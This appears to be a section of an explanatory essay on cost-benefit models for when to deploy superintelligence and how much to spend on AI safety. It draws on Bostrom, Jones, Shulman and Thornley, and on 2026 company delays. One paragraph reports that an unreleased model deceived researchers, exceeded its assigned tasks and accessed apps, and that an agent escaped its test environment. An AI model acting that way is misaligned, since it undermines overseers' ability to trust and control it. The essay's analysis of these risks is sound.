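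An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, applies maximin to artificial intelligence and argues that regulating it is better than waiting until someone can measure its costs and benefits. The argument is strongest where regulation sacrifices little and the disaster it guards against is credible. Sunstein's objection applies when holding the technology back could also end in disaster. Suppose the technology in the example would also prevent a plague that has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and would do so even if it failed in other ways. The worst case is now −1,000 without the technology and −400 with it, so maximin favours release, even if the technology is almost certain to fail. Preventing the plague adds only 50 to the expected value of release, which would be negative if the chance of failure were above 30%. The two rules would then disagree again, but this time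 maximin would favour taking the risk.

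## Do the calculations favour building advanced AI now, later or never?

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could prevent most of those deaths, more people would die with each day of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay would be justified despite those deaths. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who are alive today, whereas his earlier estimates of the number of future lives made even a tiny risk of extinction look intolerable. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die before long without it.

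### Launching now or never

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. That is about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With p for the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

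(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever p is below about 97%. The general version is:

launch if p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. Someone with a constant yearly chance of dying m lives for 1/m more years on average. The fraction is therefore the value of the life people would give up, q₀/m₀, divided by the value of the life they would gain, q₁/m₁. If quality is the same in both cases, the fraction is 40/1,400. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If quality were equal but superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

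The formula also assumes that everyone gets the treatment and that death is the worst possible result of failure. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong questioned both assumptions, and both strongly affect the result. If only 1% of people got the extra centuries, the average would be 54 years and the limit would be 25%. If a failed launch left people in servitude for 1,400 years, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the limit would be 49%.

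### Waiting for safer AI

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, so people can also launch later. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as:

p × r > (1 − p) × m₀ − m₁

The left-hand side is how fast research is raising the chance of a successful launch, where r is the rate at which it reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year, because the improvement is continuous). The right-hand side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, less a small allowance for the life people enjoy while they wait. Solving for p gives a target:

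launch when p falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the target is 18.6%. Research reaches that level in eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and in 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. These are some of the best delays for other cases:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
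| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A LessWrong reader who programmed the model found the error, and Bostrom's own formula gives the higher figure.

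Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the target risk is 69%. Once the risk is below that, another year of research saves less expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths in that year. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the target is only about 1%, but research reaches that in less than two years even from 50%. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still worth waiting for.

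If research keeps reducing the risk, repeating the calculation every year won't postpone the launch for ever, as one reader worried it would, because the risk falls towards a target that stays the same. Bostrom does see a danger of endless delay if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. By his formula, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want a launch at any risk below 54%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. He argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier date, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

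### Discounting and quality of life

In the calculation behind the 97% limit, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 of today's years, and an average of 1,400 is worth only 33. The now-or-never limit then drops to 44%. Some readers complained that 1,400 was arbitrary and a million would be just as reasonable. Without discounting, a million would raise the limit to almost 100%, but at a 3% discount rate even endless life would raise it only to 45%.

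Bostrom adds three changes one after another. He discounts at 3%, then makes life after the launch twice as good, and then lets extra years lose value as a life gets longer, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. The best delays change as follows:

| Version | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
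| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| And better life afterwards | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | 27.1 years |
| And extra years losing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

In the second row, discounting favours waiting because it gives less weight to the centuries of life that a launch might add. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting also gives a reason to launch sooner, since people want the improvement soon. These assumptions shift the best launch date by a few years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, but can shift it by decades if research cuts the risk by 1% a year. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth.

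### Hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that it falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, and 5% a year or less from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to deploy the system 1.3 years after building it. If people can also speed up development, the best plan becomes building AGI at once and then waiting the same 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

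The 1.3-year pause ends exactly when the assumed burst of progress ends, and many of his other pauses end at similar breaks in the schedule. The slogan therefore depends on the guess that the finished system will teach researchers so much so quickly. With steady progress of 5% a year and no burst, the basic model gives a wait of almost nine years for the same initial risk.

Adding safety tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. Bostrom assumes that decision-makers know only that the risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where AGI already exists, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because decision-makers no longer have to treat a safe system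 as if it might be very dangerous.

### Faster growth against extinction

The high limits in these models come mostly from the prospect of longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones first considers gains in wealth. A planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly risk of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

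A simple version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and both effects stop when people switch it off. Let a year of life be worth v times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then gains people 0.1 of a year's consumption in every later year, and puts at risk 1% of lives worth v in each of those years. They should keep going while:

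0.1 > 0.01 × v

The stopping point is v = 10. Suppose v is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar, and the speed of that rise decides everything:

| How well-being depends on consumption | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of consumption, plus a constant | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
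| −1 divided by consumption, plus a constant | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Both curves give a year of life the same value today, but different values for people far richer than anyone who has been studied. It is therefore hard to tell from present-day wages and safety spending which curve is right.

Longer life changes the answer much more than wealth does. On the second curve, even unlimited consumption would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, which justifies a one-off risk of at most 14%. Doubling everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50% if all years count equally, because extra years, unlike extra dollars, wouldn't become less valuable as they add up. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate a much higher total risk if AI lowers mortality. His 2024 model leaves out the option of buying more safety, which he took up in 2025.

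### Leaving out future generations

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the case for rushing ahead abhorrent because Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to future generations. This omission decides the result. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. The yearly loss from waiting is then 0.1% instead of 2.5%. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is below 1%.

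Even on that view, the answer isn't "never" as long as other dangers remain. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of a launch against the dangers that build up during a delay, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also thought selfish actors should accept larger risks. Spreading safety techniques may therefore fail to reduce the danger, since someone who would otherwise have held back may launch once the risk is somewhat lower.

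People could want a longer delay without putting humanity's survival first. A LessWrong reader supposed that people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With the 20% risk falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. This would cut their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 6%. This is the most damaging result for the case for haste, because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged and assumes only a modest sacrifice.

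Bostrom replied to a similar objection that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on protecting later generations, for example from nuclear waste. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Both points count against the idea that most people put the distant future first, but they don't show that people would refuse to give up a tenth of the gain if they would still have a thousand years.

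### Consent and the deaths of everyone

Häggström also objects that the model includes people's well-being but leaves out most of what they want, including whether they want to take the gamble. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life.

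Bostrom answers that someone can analyse the trade-offs of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. He presents the person-affecting view as one part of a fuller moral view and says he would not endorse it alone. This is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the paper's conclusion, where he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only on the person-affecting view.

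A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom notes that p could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3%, about 240 million, can live for centuries. One reader argued that almost anyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the first, since 240 million people could rebuild.

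Bostrom replied that the 97% shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He added that killing a random group may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting a technology develop, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes in themselves. These are good reasons not to judge the first deal by people's horror at the second. But the model leaves out these moral considerations, so nobody should read its risk limits as the risk humanity ought to accept.

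### Longer life without superintelligence

Bostrom's model makes launching AI urgent because he assumes that people will otherwise die in about 40 years. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could push the best launch date back by perhaps fifty years, and he calculates the best delays if mortality fell sharply. A critic on LessWrong complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail.

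A 10% chance of ordinary medicine achieving the 1,400 years by itself would raise life expectancy without superintelligence to 176 years and lower the now-or-never limit to 87%. The effect on timing is larger. If medicine soon gave people an average of 200 more years, the best delay would be 16 years for the 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

Bostrom replied that longevity research has made slow progress, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late, once such AI exists. It is also a reason to fund longevity research now, because if the research succeeds, everyone will lose less by waiting, whatever the risk from AI turns out to be.

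### Adopting a technology gradually

A single launch date suits a system that either kills everyone or doesn't, but many AI systems will spread one industry at a time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models that case. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back, so the harm is irreversible. The best course in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as people learn more about the danger.

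Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 3.5%, and more industries can reasonably adopt it. Adopting the technology one industry at a time in this way makes use of the option value of waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth raises the potential loss along with the gain. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm.

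Their conclusion sounds like the opposite of Bostrom's in large part because they count the output lost to a delay, whereas he counts the lives lost. Gradual adoption protects people only if a failure stays within the industries that use the technology and shows up before most of them depend on it. It would therefore help much more with an AI system that makes bad loans or misreads scans than with one that behaves well until it can take control everywhere.

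### The pause models of late 2026

Models from October and November 2026 of a pause in development assume a 75% risk if development continues at full speed and a 40% risk after a 12-month pause. They can therefore show what would follow if a year's pause removed 35 percentage points of risk, but not whether it would remove that much.

With these figures, people alive today would live another 350 years on average at full speed and 820 after the pause, according to Bostrom's basic model. The pause would still be worth taking if it cut the risk only from 75% to 74%, because a year's delay takes away little compared with the centuries at stake. The result depends much more on the risk at full speed than on the risk after the pause. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the pause would have to cut it nearly in half, to 2.7%, and if it were 1%, no one-year pause could benefit people alive today.

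The right length of the pause, and what to do afterwards, are much less certain. If research kept reducing the risk at the same rate after the first year, the best pause in the basic model would be almost five years. With 3% discounting, launching after 12 months at a 40% risk is only slightly better than never launching, and at 45% it would be worse. Someone who puts humanity's survival first would want an even longer pause, lasting as long as research kept lowering the risk faster than other dangers built up.

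A planned pause may also fail. Bostrom notes that work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, that better chips might accumulate and make later progress more sudden, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers that a leading company use its lead for safety work, but such leads last only a few months, so a 12-month pause would need an agreement among rivals. Suppose a pause that holds cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, while one that breaks down raises it to 90%. In the basic model, attempting a pause would be worthwhile if it had at least a 31% chance of holding.

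The table below shows the results of changing one input at a time in Bostrom's model. Unless otherwise noted, people have 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and future years count as much as present ones.

| Input that changes | Starting case | Best choice before | Best choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk, from 5% to 50% | Risk falls 10% a year | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
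| Yearly fall in risk, from 1% to 10% | 50% risk | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
| Discount rate, from zero to 3% | 50% risk, no safety progress | Launch now | Never launch |
| Quality of life after success, from the same to double | 50% risk, no safety progress, 3% discounting | Never launch | Launch now |
| Years expected after success, from 1,400 to 60 | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait 8 months | Wait 11 years |
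| Years expected without superintelligence, from 40 to 200 | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait 8 months | Wait 16 years |
| What counts, from existing people's lives to humanity's survival | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait 8 months | Wait 29 years |
| Risk after a 12-month pause, from 40% to 75% | 75% risk at full speed | Pause | Launch now |

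## How much safety is worth paying for, and what is done in practice?

In most of Bostrom's models, research lowers the risk at a fixed rate and people choose only how long to wait. A government could also pay to make the risk fall faster. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and calculates how much Americans should spend on making it safer. His main results count only people alive today.

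### Jones's spending rule

A typical American has an income y and spends x of it on safety, which leaves c = y − x for everything else. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If that doesn't happen, the person goes on to a remaining life worth V. Jones looks for the x that maximises:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

At the best x, one more dollar for safety does exactly as much good as one more dollar of consumption:

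u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Here u′(c) is the utility of the extra dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from the extra dollar of safety. Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by c × u′(c). The left-hand side becomes x/c, which equals s/(1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is −δ′(x) × x / δ(x), the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is V / (u′(c) × c), the money value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. At the usual $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption, that is about 180. Jones takes the risk to be 1% and guesses that 1% more spending would lower it by at least 0.01% of its level:

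0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

By this rough calculation, people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety. The full model adds a limit on what money can do. In its baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now, and no amount of spending can remove half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP halves the other half, and each further year's GDP halves what remains:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

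The best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Spending each year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
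| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of life. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth in the baseline. If safety work were a fifth as effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and spending nothing would be best. Spending nothing would also be best if the initial risk were 0.1%.

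### Ten years of effects, one year of cost

These percentages are too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so it doesn't justify spending $85,000. Yet the baseline result is to spend more than one and a half times that amount.

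The cause is a mismatch of units. The model includes ten years of effects from the spending but compares the cost with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as one year. The rough calculation has the same problem. Its 1.8% means each person should pay about $1,000 in total, or $100 a year over ten years. That is $34 billion a year for the whole country.

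If the model counts the sacrifice in every year, the best spending is zero in the baseline and every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP. But the baseline combines a fairly low risk with very expensive safety work. With an initial risk of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corrected model gives about 8% of GDP a year. With a 1% risk and safety work that costs a tenth as much, it gives about 2%. So large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or safety work is more effective than Jones assumed, and nobody has measured how effective the work is.

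Jones supports his figures with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to reduce the harm from a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Most of that loss came from people limiting their own activities. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might seem reasonable. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would lower their risk of infection, whereas a government that spent 4% of GDP on AI safety would know much less about what the money would achieve.

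The economist Joshua Gans doubts that money can buy much safety. He thinks that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main drawback of safety is lost growth, which Jones's model leaves out.

### Who would pay?

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls Jones's main message "incontrovertible" but points out that Jones doesn't say who would pay. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

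To see what governments do in that position, she looks at asteroids. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. She guesses that this halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an impact would devastate the country. Over ten years, the risk to each American falls by 1.2 in 100,000:

$3 billion / (340 million × 0.000012) ≈ $0.75 million per life

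That is a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones would use for people who will be ten years older when the danger arrives. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Voters may still care about extinction despite the low figure. In a 2023 poll, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority. Chevalier suggests that people may not be able to tell whether spending on such a small risk is enough, and AI is harder to judge because experts disagree about the probability.

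Free-riding could also be worse with AI than with asteroids, since no country profits from leaving an asteroid on course. Countries and companies can profit from developing AI quickly while others hold back. According to Gilson (2026), Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory expects the others to race regardless of what it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research. The tax would make all the companies it covers contribute, but it wouldn't reach chips in countries that refused to join.

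### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis support more spending?

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't count. They don't want to base policy on the value of future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept.

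Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect the measures to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

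Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures at most steps, so their result depends mainly on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. The measures would break even at about 0.06 points. To support the 0.1 figure, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it. The figure also implies that each dollar removes more than twenty times as much risk as in Jones's baseline. The two estimates cover different risks, but the gap shows how uncertain the measures' effectiveness is.

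About $300 billion of the cost is for defence against pandemics and only up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the argument is much less about AI than it may appear. The AI spending could still pass the test by itself fairly easily. On Ord's figures, AI has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, and $10 billion would be well spent if it removed 1/700 of that risk.

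A common objection is that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000. The $10 million in Jones's calculation is 2,000 times as much, but it is only partly comparable, because it is the most that Americans would pay for their own safety rather than the price of saving someone. If Shulman and Thornley are right about the 0.1 points, their measures would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is sixteen times the charities' price. A donor who counts everyone alive equally, and nobody in the future, should give to the charities first, at least until they can no longer save lives so cheaply. A government deciding what to spend on its own citizens' safety can accept this and still fund the measures, because it already pays far more than $80,000 a life for safer roads.

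Other countries would benefit too, so they could share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost more than it is worth to the United States alone, but if a group of countries split the bill, each would gain.

### Numerical limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of older technologies often set a numerical limit on risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, the country could expect about one damaged core a century from its roughly 94 reactors.

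The limit for aircraft is stricter. A failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft must have a chance below one in a billion per hour of flight. American regulators derived this limit from past accidents, which happened about once per million hours. About a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred systems whose failure could destroy it, and divided the one-in-ten-million chance equally among them.

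No manufacturer can fly a billion hours to test this, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Such an estimate is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had underestimated how dangerous a fault in one control system could be.

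By these standards, published estimates of the risk from AI are extremely high. LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. On that estimate, an average person has at least a 0.5% chance of being killed, or about 7 in 100,000 a year. This is more than a hundred times the limit for someone living beside a reactor.

### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly base their safety thresholds on what a model can do, not on the probability of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that the company's model Astra reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra that month, but reaching the threshold meant that stronger safeguards were required.

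The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes a similar approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk by what their models can do, and they may add probability estimates to these definitions. They also have to assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, but can do so in words. Each company then decides which risks are acceptable and explains why. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit and manufacturers have to show that they meet it.

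The main reason to base thresholds on capabilities is that developers can test them. A laboratory can check whether a model breaks into a protected network, but it has no failure records from which to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. That chance also depends on who uses the model, how well others defend themselves and whether the safeguards work. But a capability threshold doesn't limit the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. Two companies could release equally capable models, one with safeguards that fail once in a thousand attacks and the other with safeguards that fail once in ten, and both could report that they had put safeguards in place.

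Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a proposal to extend this approach to superintelligence. OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on a series of capability limits and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. It suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. Companies can easily compare scores if they use the same text, but a model that predicts text well may be either safe or dangerous. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

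### What companies gave up in 2026

AI companies have nevertheless delayed or cancelled work because of safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI cited a safety standard, not a probability of harm. The model had been due to launch in October and was expected to work much better without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation may have set it back only a month or two. According to Constantin, an AI agent had also broken out of its test environment, and OpenAI responded in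 September by temporarily halting work on its strongest models. The company has called the competitive disadvantage "real" without quantifying it.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress that same month. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a complete halt because he thinks it is unachievable, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states get ahead.

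Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI development is not fixed, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. In the rule for the dam, this is a claim about r, the share of the risk that a remedy removes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. The objection matters because the case for continuing depends on r being large, and a company that overestimates r will go ahead when it should stop.

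Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These delays show that Gans was too pessimistic about whether companies would ever slow down, but they are far shorter than the drastic slowdown he had in mind. The 14-day wait is useful only if Anthropic learns something that could change what it does next.

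Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased AI models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both will switch to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but withheld the details, so outsiders can't estimate the probability of an attack.

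The companies hardly need to know that probability, because they were going to switch anyway and the only extra cost is that of switching sooner. Suppose the earlier switch costs a company $50 million and prevents nearly all of a possible $10 billion loss. Switching early is then worthwhile if the chance of that loss during the time saved is above about 0.5%. Waiting could also do permanent damage, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to decrypt them.

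### Spending on resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan want society to rely more on protections of this kind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had already rejected probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy in 2024, and governments can build resilience without such estimates.

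The approach works when a protection is also useful against ordinary dangers. Shulman and Thornley defend their pandemic measures on this basis. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which would cover the measures' whole cost. People who disagree about whether AI will help someone create a new virus can still agree to pay for early detection and better protective equipment.

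Resilience protects less against the danger that most worries Bostrom and Jones. Better hospitals and backup systems help people recover from a disaster, but they can't reverse extinction, and if people permanently lost control of AI, they might be unable to repair the damage. Some measures against that danger, such as delaying a powerful model or studying how to control it, have few other benefits. Whether those measures are worthwhile still depends on how likely the danger is and how much they would reduce it.
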